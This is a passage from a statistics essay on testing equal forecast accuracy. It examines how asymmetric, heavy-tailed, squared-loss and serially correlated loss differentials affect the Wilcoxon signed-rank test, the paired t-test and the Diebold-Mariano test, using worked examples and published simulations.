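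Urbano traces the popularity of the signed-rank test to textbooks. In a review of 25 textbooks, 18 describe non-parametric methods, which include the signed-rank test, as making no assumptions, and the other seven describe them as making few. Ten include a table or decision tree for choosing a test, and most of these recommend non-parametric tests for non-normal data. About half of the 25 books don't mention that the signed-rank test assumes symmetry.

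To measure the consequences, Urbano simulated differentials with a mean of exactly zero from four non-normal distributions. One was asymmetric, one had heavy tails, one could take only certain values and one had several peaks. For each distribution and each of four sample sizes, he drew 100,000 samples and counted how often each test rejected at the 5% level. The asymmetric distribution gave these false positive rates:

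| Number of pairs | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 62.9% | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

The rate in the first row is zero because the signed-rank test can never reject at the 5% level with only five pairs. For the other three distributions, which were symmetric or nearly so, both tests had rejection rates within 0.2 percentage points of 5% with 50 or more pairs. So non-normality alone did not distort either test's rejection rate at those sample sizes, and asymmetry caused nearly all of the distortion.

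Urbano then calibrated the asymmetry to real data, using 1,209 sets of search results submitted to TREC, a long-running evaluation of retrieval systems. Pairing systems within each competition gave 53,703 comparisons. For each one he calculated the skewness of the differences over 50 topics. Skewness is a measure of asymmetry that equals zero for a symmetric distribution. He then simulated differentials with a mean of zero at six levels of skewness taken from these data:

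| Skewness | Approximate percentile in the TREC data | Signed-rank, 50 pairs | Signed-rank, 500 pairs | t-test, 50 pairs | t-test, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25th | 5.2% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 50th | 6.1% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 75th | 9.2% | 45.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 90th | 14.1% | 75.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 99th | 31.6% | 99.2% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 99.9th | 49.3% | 100% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

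The differential of +1 or −9 has a skewness of −2.7, more extreme than nine in ten of these comparisons. At the median skewness, the signed-rank test's false positive rate is 6.1% with 50 topics, which few analysts would worry about, but three times the nominal rate with 500 pairs. Two years of daily forecasts make about 500 pairs, so the higher rate is the relevant one for much work in finance, if loss differentials there are comparably skewed. Urbano's data come from search engines, so they can't show whether that is the case.

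Urbano recommends that information retrieval researchers stop using the test. He describes it as formally a test of the median that becomes a test of symmetry under asymmetry. Both descriptions are slightly inaccurate. The test can favour B when the median favours A, as in the 60/40 example, and it can miss strong asymmetry at any sample size, as in the example where the difference is +1 with probability 0.707 and −9 otherwise. These inaccuracies don't affect the simulations.

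Two earlier simulation studies by Javier Parapar and colleagues found that the signed-rank test did keep to its nominal error rate on retrieval data, and recommended it. Urbano attributes this to their method, which generated both systems' scores independently from the same model and labelled them X and Y afterwards, making the scores exchangeable. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The test keeps to its nominal rate when the null hypothesis is exchangeability but not when it is equal means, and the disagreement is about which hypothesis describes two equally good systems. Exchangeability seems hard to defend for two models built on different principles, which will rarely fail on the same days and by the same amounts even if their average losses are equal.

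Döhrn's label-swapping test also assumes exchangeability, but asymmetry affects it less because it adds up the differentials instead of their ranks. Flipping the signs at random produces totals whose variance is the sum of the squared differentials. If the true mean is zero, the actual total in a long record has about the same variance, so the test's false positive rate approaches 5%, as the t-test's does.

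### Power in return for the assumption

The main reason to use the signed-rank test is its power when the differentials are symmetric. Statisticians compare tests by their relative efficiency, a concept that E. J. G. Pitman introduced in lectures in 1948–49. If one test needs 1,000 observations to detect a small difference as reliably as a second test does with 900, its efficiency relative to the second is 0.9. Formally, relative efficiency is the limit of this ratio as the samples grow and the difference shrinks toward zero.

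The pair-counting formula gives the efficiency in a few steps. Let the differentials have a symmetric density *f* with standard deviation σ, and shift them all by a small amount δ in A's favour. The sum of two differentials then shifts by 2δ, and the density of that sum at zero is ∫*f*². So the shift raises the probability of a positive sum by about 2δ∫*f*². The share of pairs with a positive sum has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*), which gives an expected z-score of 2√(3*n*) δ∫*f*². For the t-test, the expected z-score is √*n* δ/σ. Both grow with the square root of *n*, so squaring their ratio gives the ratio of the sample sizes:

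relative efficiency = 12σ²(∫*f*²)².

| Distribution of the differentials | Efficiency relative to the t-test |
|---|---|
| Parabola-shaped (Epanechnikov) | 0.864 |
| Normal | 0.955 |
| Uniform | 1.00 |
| Double exponential (Laplace) | 1.50 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 1.90 |

For normal data, the signed-rank test's asymptotic efficiency relative to the t-test is exactly 3/π. According to *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022), this amounts to wasting about one observation in 22, a small loss given that the t-test is the best possible test for such data. The signed-rank test has the advantage when tails are heavy, as *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) also notes. It then needs fewer observations than the t-test, because a few huge differentials inflate *s* but can take no more than the top few ranks.

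Efficiency relative to the t-test is lowest when the density is a parabola. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that it never falls below 0.864 when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, and that the same bound holds for the centre of a single symmetric distribution, which is the case that matters for paired losses. An analyst who chooses the signed-rank test therefore loses the equivalent of at most 13.6% of the observations. The efficiency has no upper limit. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013), in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"*, recall that the result surprised statisticians in the late 1950s, when many of them believed rank tests were convenient but wasteful.

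All of these figures assume that a better model shifts the whole distribution of the differential by a constant. Rosenblatt and Benjamini (2013), in *Another argument in favour of Wilcoxon's signed rank test*, consider a different kind of improvement, in which only some observations change. A drug that helps a fraction of patients is one example, and a forecasting model that does better only on certain kinds of day would be another. They take standard normal data and replace a small fraction of it with draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². From the quantities in their proof, the efficiency of the signed-rank test relative to the t-test is

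3[2Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) − 1]²/μ²,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (The formula they print has a 9 in place of the 3, but the 3 follows from their own slopes and variances, and only the 3 gives the standard 3/π for small μ when σ = 1.) With μ = 0.2, the efficiency is about 1.7 if the affected observations have a variance of 0.1, and 0.95 if they have a variance of 1. In a brain-imaging study with 27,401 locations, the signed-rank test found 11,817 active ones and the t-test 11,037.

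Rosenblatt and Benjamini's intuition is that the t-test responds to a shift in location, while the signed-rank test also responds to a change in shape. This is an advantage in their setting, where the data are exactly normal under the null hypothesis, so any change in shape is a real effect. In Urbano's simulations, the same sensitivity produces the false positives.

### Checking for symmetry first

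Benavoli and colleagues say that, strictly, the signed-rank test should be run only if the differentials first pass a test for symmetry. They think this doesn't work well because failing to reject symmetry is not evidence of symmetry, and because running two tests in sequence calls for a correction for multiple testing. They note that nobody runs the preliminary test in common practice, and they don't run it either.

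The symmetry test that Ammous and colleagues offer compares the distribution of *D* with that of −*D*. Its null hypothesis is therefore symmetry about zero, the same as the signed-rank test's, so a rejection would end the analysis without showing which model is better. A useful preliminary test would have to check for symmetry about an unknown centre and detect slight asymmetry in long records, where it does the most harm. In Urbano's simulations with 5,000 pairs, a skewness of only 0.25 raised the signed-rank test's false positive rate to 32%. A symmetry test has little power in short records, so it would miss the skewness of 1.5 that raises the rate to 14% with 50 pairs.

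Benavoli and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, which doesn't assume symmetry. It estimates the distribution of the differences from the data and gives a probability distribution for P(*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> > 0). The analyst can also set a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point of accuracy, and the method then estimates the probability that the two models are practically equivalent. This avoids the wrong null distribution, but the method still estimates the pair probability. For the differential of +1 or −9, a long record would give an estimate near 0.81, and the analyst would conclude that A is better.

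### The average day or the typical day

Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on what the user needs from the forecasts. A model that wins nine days out of ten is better on a typical day, which matters to some users, such as those who consult the forecast only once or suspect that the extreme losses come from data errors. With very heavy tails, the mean is also hard to estimate, since it depends on a few rare days that the record may not contain. DelSole and Tippett's test compares models on typical days by counting wins, and they list among its advantages that it assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors.

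An example in the R manual shows the test's robustness to outliers. It applies the test to the whole numbers from −2 to 12, then replaces the 12 with 1,000. The p-value and the estimated pseudomedian of 5 don't change, but the mean rises from 5 to 70.9. The pseudomedian is the better summary if the 1,000 is a typing mistake, but if it is the loss from a hedge that failed, an estimate of 5 doesn't reflect the most important day in the record.

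The pair-counting formula makes the choice more concrete. The sum *D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> is positive when A's total loss over two randomly chosen days is lower than B's. The sign test makes the same comparison for a single day. The comparison can also cover longer periods, and with the differential of +1 or −9 the answer depends heavily on how long the period is:

| Number of days over which losses add up | Probability that A's total loss is lower |
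|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.52 |

The two models are equally good over a long period, because the total differential depends on the mean differential, which is zero. If the mean were not zero, the probability that a given model does better would approach 0 or 1 as the period grew, depending on the sign of the mean.

It is hard to think of a user whose losses add up over exactly two days. For someone exposed for a single day, the sign test is more direct. Someone who bears the losses day after day, such as a trading desk or an electricity company, needs to compare means, and so needs the t-test or, if the differentials are correlated over time, the Diebold-Mariano test. The signed-rank test makes most sense when the differentials are close to symmetric. The mean, median and pseudomedian then have the same sign, so all three identify the same model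 as better, and under heavy tails the signed-rank test needs fewer observations than the t-test to detect the difference.

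## What changes when the errors are squared

On the ten-day record from the section on p-values, the signed-rank test favoured model A with a p-value of 0.0098 when the losses were absolute errors. With squared errors, the p-value is 0.43.

Factoring the difference of two squares shows why:

*e*<sub>B</sub>² − *e*<sub>A</sub>² = (|*e*<sub>B</sub>| − |*e*<sub>A</sub>|)(|*e*<sub>B</sub>| + |*e*<sub>A</sub>|).

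The squared-loss differential is the absolute-loss differential multiplied by the sum of the two models' absolute errors that day. Because this sum is never negative, squaring changes the size of a differential but never its sign. After squaring, a small gap between two poor forecasts can be larger than a big gap between two good ones.

| Day | Absolute-loss differential | Sum of absolute errors | Squared-loss differential | Rank, absolute | Rank, squared |
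|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.47 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.52 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.55 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.84 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.91 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 11.5 | −5.75 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | −0.9 | 17.1 | −15.39 | 2 | 10 |

Squaring the errors moves B's two wins from the smallest ranks, 1 and 2, to the largest, 9 and 10. W− therefore rises from 3 to 19, and W+ falls from 52 to 36. Of the 1,024 sign patterns, 221 have a W− of 19 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 442/1,024, or 0.43.

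The averages disagree too. A has the lower mean absolute error, 1.67 against 2.61, but B has a slightly lower mean squared error, 11.613 against 11.745. The p-values of three tests are:

| Test | Absolute errors | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Signed-rank test | 0.0098 | 0.43 |
| Paired t-test | 0.009 | 0.95 |

The sign test gives the same result in both columns because it uses only the signs of the differences. DelSole and Tippett use this when they define the better forecast as the one closer to the observation, which is always the same forecast under squared and absolute error.

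Squaring can reorder the ranks even when the errors are less extreme than those on days 9 and 10. In Döhrn's five-year example, forecaster B was more accurate only in year 3, when the absolute errors were 2.0 and 1.7. The difference between them is the second smallest of the five when measured in absolute errors but the fourth smallest in squared errors, because both forecasters missed by more in year 3 than in years 1 and 4. Squaring therefore raises the two-sided p-value from 18.8% to 43.8%.

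### When either loss gives a valid test

If the two models' errors are exchangeable and the days are independent, the signed-rank test is valid with absolute or squared errors. *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy* (Luger, 2004), a Bank of Canada working paper, proves that this holds for any loss function because exchangeability makes the loss differentials symmetric about zero.

Luger's proof covers a class of tests whose statistics sum, over the days, the differential's sign multiplied by a non-decreasing function of its size. A constant function gives the sign test, the rank gives the signed-rank test, and the size itself gives a label-swapping test like Döhrn's. All of these tests hold the sizes fixed and treat only the signs as random, so squaring the errors changes the sizes but leaves positive and negative signs equally likely. The proof doesn't require the differential to have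 a variance, or even a mean.

Validity means only that each test has the right false positive rate. The two tests can still give different p-values on the same data, as they do on the ten days, and differ in power, as Döhrn's simulations showed for the label-swapping test. An analyst also can't run the test both ways and report the smaller p-value, because each version rejects a true null hypothesis up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10%.

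Diebold and Mariano noted that loss differentials often look symmetric in practice, and Luger suggests that exchangeability may explain this. He also applies his tests to forecasts of Canadian and US interest rates, and concludes that errors from estimated models can be exchangeable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because failing to reject exchangeability doesn't establish it.

If model A usually has slightly smaller errors but model B has smaller errors in turbulent periods, their errors are not exchangeable, because swapping the labels changes the joint distribution. This common pattern appears in the ten-day record. The choice of loss matters most in such cases, because squaring gives more weight to the turbulent days and so to B's wins.

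### Why squared differentials are skewed

Squared errors can't be negative, but they have no upper limit. If one model's errors vary more in size than the other's, its squared errors have the longer right tail, and the difference between the two models' squared errors has a long tail on one side.

For independent losses, the variances add and the third central moments, which measure asymmetry, subtract. If both models have normal errors with mean zero and standard deviations σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub>, the skewness of the squared-loss differential is

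2√2 (σ<sub>B</sub>⁶ − σ<sub>A</sub>⁶) / (σ<sub>A</sub>⁴ + σ<sub>B</sub>⁴)<sup>3/2</sup>.

With standard deviations of 3.5 and 5.0, as in the simulated example in the first section, the squared-loss differential has a skewness of 1.8, compared with 0.36 for the absolute-loss differential. B does have the larger mean squared error in this case, so a rejection in A's favour would be correct.

The skew causes false positives when the mean squared errors are equal but the errors are distributed differently. Suppose B misses by 1 every day, while A is right on three days out of four and misses by 2 on the fourth. Both have a mean squared error of 1. The squared-loss differential, B's squared error minus A's, is +1 with probability 0.75 and −3 with probability 0.25. Its mean is zero, but the differentials from two independent days have a positive sum with probability 0.75² = 0.56.

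With a tiny random amount added to each differential to avoid ties, the signed-rank test on squared errors rejects in about 17% of 50-day records and 68% of 500-day records. Nearly all of these rejections favour A. The paired t-test rejects in about 6% of 50-day records. The signed-rank test's rejections come from the same failure of symmetry that raised the false positive rate in Urbano's simulations.

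A has the lower mean absolute error in this example, 0.5 against 1, so a rejection by the signed-rank test on absolute errors would correctly indicate a difference in that mean. The test also tends to favour A on squared errors, but it would be wrong to report that result as a difference in mean squared error.

### Heavy tails

The t-test did well in that example because the differentials had a finite variance. Squaring the errors makes this harder to guarantee, because the variance of a squared error is the mean of *e*⁴ minus the square of the mean of *e*², which is finite only if the error has a finite fourth moment.

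A heavy-tailed error has a tail index κ if the probability that it exceeds a large number *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*<sup>−κ</sup>. Its moments of order higher than κ are infinite. The squared error exceeds *x* when the error exceeds √*x*, which has a probability roughly proportional to *x*<sup>−κ/2</sup>, so squaring halves the tail index. An error with an index of 3 has a finite variance, but its square has an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance.

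Subtracting the losses can undo some of this. Since *e*<sub>B</sub> − *e*<sub>A</sub> = *f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>, the squared-loss differential also equals

(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)(2*y* − *f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>).

The outcome *y* appears only to the first power in the squared-error differential. If two models forecast daily stock returns and both forecasts stay within a narrow range, the differential has roughly the same tails as the return itself, and its variance can be finite even when the variance of each squared error is infinite. This argument doesn't carry over to volatility forecasts, because the models may disagree most in the same turbulent periods that produce extreme outcomes, making both factors of the differential large at once.

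Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, explain how heavy squaring can make the tails. Some economists have argued that stock returns have a tail index of about 3. Realised volatility, a sum of squared returns, should then have an index of 1.5, and a squared error in forecasting it may have an index of 0.75. A variable with an index below 1 has no finite mean, so the mean squared error of such forecasts may not exist. In an earlier working paper, Kim, Meddahi and Yamashita found indices that low in real loss differentials. Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, points out that the usual inference methods, whether based on the normal curve or a bootstrap, assume that the loss differential has more than two finite moments.

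Frederiksen and colleagues measured the harm to the Diebold-Mariano test by simulation. They generated 10,000 correlated series with a mean of exactly zero for each setting and tested at the 5% level. In one version the noise was symmetric, and in the other 90% of its extreme values were on one side. They also tried a subsampling test, which calculates the same kind of statistic on short stretches of the record and takes its critical values from those results instead of from the normal curve. The rejection rates were:

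| Tail index of the differentials | Diebold-Mariano, symmetric, 1,000 days | Diebold-Mariano, skewed, 1,000 days | Diebold-Mariano, skewed, 100,000 days | Subsampling, skewed, 1,000 days | Subsampling, skewed, 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
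| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

Infinite variance alone has little effect on the test's rejection rate, which stays near 5% when the tails are symmetric. With skewed tails, the test rejects far too often at the lower indices, and a hundred times as much data barely helps. A typical record contains too few of the rare extreme values on the heavy side, so its mean falls on the other side of zero. A longer record contains those values but lacks even rarer, larger ones.

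The signed-rank test does not solve the problem of skewed tails. Two independent draws from the skewed distribution with an index of 1.5 have a positive sum with probability 0.36. With 500 days the expected z-score is about −5.5, so the test would reject almost every time, while the Diebold-Mariano test in the table rejects 18% of the time. But under symmetric heavy tails, the signed-rank test keeps its false positive rate and has much more power than the t-test. The relative efficiency in the previous section is proportional to the variance of the differentials, so it becomes infinite when the variance does.

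Real differentials can be both heavy-tailed and skewed. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of the daily return on the exchange rate between the Korean won and the US dollar, using 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025 and a loss that grew in proportion to the error. The differentials between a model of changing volatility and one of the methods that use only a rolling window of past returns had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and about 86% of the extreme differentials went against the rolling-window method. The volatility model was significantly better than all nine rivals by the Diebold-Mariano test, but by the subsampling test it was not significantly better than any of the three rolling-window methods. The errors were not squared, and squaring them would have halved the tail index.

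A record may also contain no extreme days at all. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) considers interval forecasts, where a narrower interval gives a small gain every day and a large loss on the rare day when the outcome falls outside it. It proves that, when misses are rare, the Diebold-Mariano test tends to reject in favour of the narrower interval whether or not it is better. The probability of this is at least (1 − *p*)<sup>T</sup>, where *p* is the daily probability of a miss and *T* is the number of days. With *p* = 0.001 and 250 days, this is 78%. Any test that strictly controls its error rate has almost no power in that situation. Squaring gives more weight to rare large errors only if the record contains them.

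Some of these rejections favour the wrong model. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) counts these separately as type III errors, rejections in which the model with the lower average loss in the sample is worse in the long run.

### Other choices that reorder the ranks

Raising the absolute errors to the power 1.5 instead of squaring them gives a W− of 14 and a p-value of 0.19 for the ten days, between the results for absolute and squared errors. Any positive power leaves the signs of the daily differences in loss unchanged.

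A percentage error is the error divided by the realised value. Both models have the same divisor on a given day, so again the signs of the differentials don't change, but their sizes do. Suppose the series stood at 10 on the first eight days and at 40 on the last two. B's two wins then have the smallest squared percentage differentials, with ranks 1 and 2, and the p-value returns to 0.0098. Percentage errors are useful when a miss of 5 matters less on a total of 1,000 than on a total of 10. But they become very large when the realised value is near zero, so a few such days can take the top ranks.

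Taking the logarithm of each loss turns the differential into the logarithm of the ratio of the two losses. The signs don't change, and squaring the errors first no longer affects the ranks, since it only doubles every logarithm. On the ten days, this gives a W− of 3 and a p-value of 0.0098. The weakness of this approach is that a loss near zero has a large negative logarithm, so a day on which one model misses by 0.001 and the other by 0.1 outranks a day on which they miss by 1 and 50.

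Taking logarithms of the series itself can reverse the signs, so it can affect even the sign test. If the outcome is 100, forecast A is 60 and forecast B is 145, A is closer, with an error of 40 against 45. On a logarithmic scale the errors are 0.51 and −0.37, so B is closer. Loss functions that penalize errors more in one direction can also reverse signs. If the loss per unit is three times as large for forecasts that are too low as for those that are too high, a forecast that is 2 too low has a larger loss than one that is 3 too high.

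Kornbrot (1990), in *The rank difference test*, proposed a test whose result does not depend on the transformation, as long as the transformation keeps the order of the data. According to RDocumentation, a site for R packages, the signed-rank test subtracts before it ranks, so a transformation such as squaring can change the ranks. Kornbrot's test instead ranks all the observations together, subtracts the ranks within each pair, and runs the signed-rank test on those differences.

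Applied to the ten days, the test ranks the twenty absolute errors from 1 to 20, with midranks for ties. On day 10, A's 9.0 is the largest error and B's 8.1 the second largest, so A's rank is only 1 higher than B's. A's rank is also 1 higher on day 9, and at least 6 lower on every other day. W− is 3, and the exact p-value is 0.0098 whether the loss is absolute or squared error. However, the test measures neither mean absolute error nor mean squared error. It has the correct null distribution under exchangeability, but it can't show that a model with rare, very large errors has a higher average loss.

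### Squared errors when the outcome is a noisy proxy

Comparing mean squared errors can rank forecasts correctly even when the outcome is measured with noise, an advantage that rank tests lose. Volatility is never observed directly, so analysts score variance forecasts against a proxy such as the day's squared return, which is right on average but very noisy. The difference in squared errors, (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)(2*y* − *f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>), is linear in the outcome *y*, so adding noise to *y* doesn't change the expected difference if the noise has a mean of zero given the forecasts. Comparing mean squared errors therefore gives the right order in the long run, as long as the means exist, whereas comparing mean absolute errors may not.

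For example, suppose the true variance is 1 every day and returns are normal, so the proxy is the square of a standard normal variable. Forecast A is always 1, which is correct, and forecast B is always 0.5. The squared-loss differential, B's loss minus A's, is the proxy minus 0.75.

| Comparison against the proxy | Result | Forecast favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared loss | A's is lower by 0.25 | A |
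| Mean absolute loss | B's is lower by 0.11 | B |
| Days on which the forecast is closer | B on 61% of days | B |
| Pairs of days with a positive sum, squared loss | 47% | B |

Only the mean of the squared errors identifies the correct forecast, which is 1. The squared return is usually small and occasionally large, with a mean of 1 but a median of about 0.45, so forecast B, at 0.5, is closer to it on most days. A signed-rank test on the squared errors still picks B in long enough records, because B has the lower average squared error in most pairs of days.

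*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) reports a related problem for a test of mean losses. In its simulations, the true outcome has a symmetric distribution, so absolute error is a sensible loss. When a noisy proxy replaces the outcome, the test on absolute errors no longer has the right false positive rate, and in some cases its power falls as the sample grows. The test on squared errors doesn't have these problems.

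An analyst comparing volatility forecasts therefore faces a conflict, because squared loss allows for noise in the proxy but also produces the heaviest tails. A better proxy, such as realised volatility from intraday returns, reduces the noise, but true volatility has heavy tails of its own.

### Choosing the loss before testing

Because the conclusion can depend on the loss function, the analyst should choose the loss before looking at the results, based on what the forecast is for. Diebold and Lopez note that rankings can differ greatly between loss functions and between forecast horizons, and that some economists skip statistical losses and compare the profits or utility that different forecasts would have produced. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* allows losses that are neither quadratic nor symmetric, so the Diebold-Mariano test can accommodate such choices.

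If a retailer loses about the same amount on every unsold item and every lost sale, absolute error is a fair approximation of its cost. A power company that buys any shortfall on a market where the price rises with the amount bought has a cost that grows faster than the error, so squared error is a closer approximation. Squared error would be an unfair score for forecasters who were asked for the median, because it rewards forecasting the mean.

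Even when the forecast should be a mean, squared error is only one of many consistent losses, meaning losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the mean. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions* (2017) notes that these losses can rank the same forecasts differently when the models are misspecified or contain estimation error, as practically all do. It proposes testing whether one forecast outperforms the other under every consistent loss. Such a result is hard to dispute, but the two forecasts may well rank differently under different losses, and then the choice has to depend on how much different errors matter to the user.

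The signed-rank test on squared errors is a poor choice for a user who cares about mean squared error. Squaring makes the largest errors count for more, and ranking then discards most of that extra weight. B's advantage of 15.39 on day 10 is larger than A's combined advantage of 9.52 over the first five days, but it gets a rank of 10, while the ranks of those five days sum to 15. The W+ of 36 is above its null mean of 27.5 and so favours A, although B has the lower mean squared error (11.613 against 11.745). The p-value of 0.43 is therefore not a test of the difference in mean squared error.

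The paired t-test does compare those figures, and its p-value of 0.95 means that the record doesn't show a difference between them. Without day 10, the mean squared errors would be 4.05 for A and 5.61 for B, so the order depends on a single day. If the days are correlated, the Diebold-Mariano test should replace the t-test. If the differentials have heavy, lopsided tails, subsampling gives safer critical values than the normal distribution.

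Someone who wants to know which model is usually closer should use the sign test and describe the result in those terms. For example, the abstract of *Comparing Forecast Skill* reports that two climate models outperform the other single models in the sense that their squared error is smaller "more frequently", not that their mean squared error is lower. This would also be true of their absolute error.

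The signed-rank test on squared errors is still useful for testing exchangeability, for example when two versions of a model should differ only in their random seeds. A rejection then shows that the versions differ in some way, but not that the favoured one has the lower mean squared error.

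## Errors that are correlated over time

The signed-rank test assumes that loss differentials are independent, and forecast records often violate this assumption. Suppose an analyst scores two models every month on their forecasts of the current quarter's sales, and whichever model is closer in one month of a quarter is also closer in the other two. Two quarters then give six differentials but only two independent outcomes. If the models are equally good, the same model wins both quarters half the time, and six differentials with the same sign give a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis in half of all such records.

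### Where the correlation comes from

One source is overlap between forecasts. A forecast made *h* months ahead misses all the news that arrives in those *h* months. If the forecast is otherwise as good as possible, its error is

ε<sub>t+h</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>t+h−1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>h−1</sub>ε<sub>t+1</sub>,

where each ε is one month's unforeseeable shock and the *b*'s are fixed weights. With *h* = 3, the March forecast for June misses the shocks of April, May and June, and the April forecast for July misses those of May, June and July. The two errors have two shocks in common. The errors for June and September have none in common, so the correlation stops after *h* − 1 months.

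The other source of correlation is a model that stays wrong for several periods in a row. A model that misses a change in shoppers' habits will forecast too high every month until someone re-estimates it. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, notes that even one-step forecasts often have correlated errors for this kind of reason.

The test uses the differentials, however, and these can be much less correlated over time than the errors. Diebold and Lopez point out that the correlation due to overlap may be common to both models and disappear when the analyst subtracts one loss from the other. The squared-loss differential, as shown in the previous section, is the gap between the two forecasts multiplied by the sum of the two errors. If the gap varies around zero independently from month to month, and independently of the errors, the differentials are uncorrelated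 however persistent the errors are. If one model forecasts higher than the other for a year at a time, the differentials remain correlated. Diebold therefore recommends plotting the loss differentials and examining their autocorrelations, which are the correlations between values one month apart, two months apart and so on.

### How often the test then rejects

W+ depends on the sum of the signed ranks, meaning each rank with the sign of its differential attached. Suppose that the signed ranks behave like a first-order autoregression, in which each value equals a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new random amount. Values *k* days apart then have a correlation of ρ<sup>k</sup>, and in a long record the variance of the sum is larger than under independence by a factor of

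1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard deviation is 1.73 times as large as the usual formula assumes. A z-score of 1.96 is then only 1.13 true standard deviations from the mean, and chance produces a result that extreme 26% of the time.

| Correlation between neighbouring days | Variance multiplied by | Independent days worth as much as 250 | False positive rate of a 5% test |
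|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 205 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 135 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 83 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 44 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 13 | 65% |

Collecting more data does not reduce these rates, because the factor stays the same as the record grows.

Overlap between forecast periods can by itself distort a test in a similar way. Suppose both models' errors are normal and each is the sum of the last *h* monthly shocks, all of equal variance. Three-month-ahead errors then have correlations of 2/3 at a lag of one month and 1/3 at two months. The correlations of the squared-loss differentials are the squares of these, 4/9 and 1/9. A paired t-test on a long series of these differentials rejects a true null hypothesis about 18% of the time. For twelve-month-ahead forecasts, the rate is about 49%.

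### Why volatility clustering can be harmless

Financial errors tend to be large for weeks and then small for weeks, but Luger proves that this dependence need not affect the signed-rank test. He writes the differential as *d*<sub>t</sub> = σ<sub>t</sub>η<sub>t</sub>, where η<sub>t</sub> is an independent draw from a symmetric distribution and σ<sub>t</sub> is a scale that can depend on the sizes of past differentials. A large differential yesterday makes a large one more likely today but does not help predict which model will do better. Given all the sizes, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so W+ has its usual distribution.

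The argument fails if the sizes carry information about the signs. Suppose the first day's differential is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second day's differential has a random sign, and its size is 3 if the first was positive and 0.5 if it was negative. The four equally likely outcomes give W+ values of 3, 1, 1 and 0, whereas two independent days would give 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, note that errors whose variance depends on past errors add autocorrelation to the loss differential. For example, if each model's error variance is a constant plus half that model's last squared error, tomorrow's expected squared-loss differential is half of today's. Neighbouring differentials then have a correlation of 0.5, and the model that did worse today will probably do worse tomorrow.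 If turbulence instead raises both models' variances equally, as a market crash might, each differential is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

### Splitting the record

Diebold and Mariano suggested a way to use the signed-rank test with overlapping forecasts. If differentials *h* or more periods apart are independent, taking every *h*-th one gives a subsample without serial correlation. With 60 monthly forecasts at *h* = 3, the first subsample has months 1, 4, 7, ..., 58, the second starts at month 2 and the third at month 3. Each has 20 differentials. The analyst runs the test on each subsample at 5%/3, or 1.67%, and rejects the null hypothesis if any of the three tests rejects. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the three tests' chances, so the overall rate is at most 5%.

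This protection reduces the test's power. If the 60 differentials are in fact independent and their true mean is 0.4 standard deviations, then by the normal approximation a 5% test on the full record would detect the difference 87% of the time and the split test 62% of the time. Diebold and Lopez also mention testing only one subsample at the full 5%, which would detect it 43% of the time here.

The split is impractical at long horizons. At *h* = 12, the threshold for each subsample is 0.42%, and the signed-rank test needs at least nine pairs to produce a p-value that low. Twelve subsamples of nine pairs require nine years of monthly forecasts.

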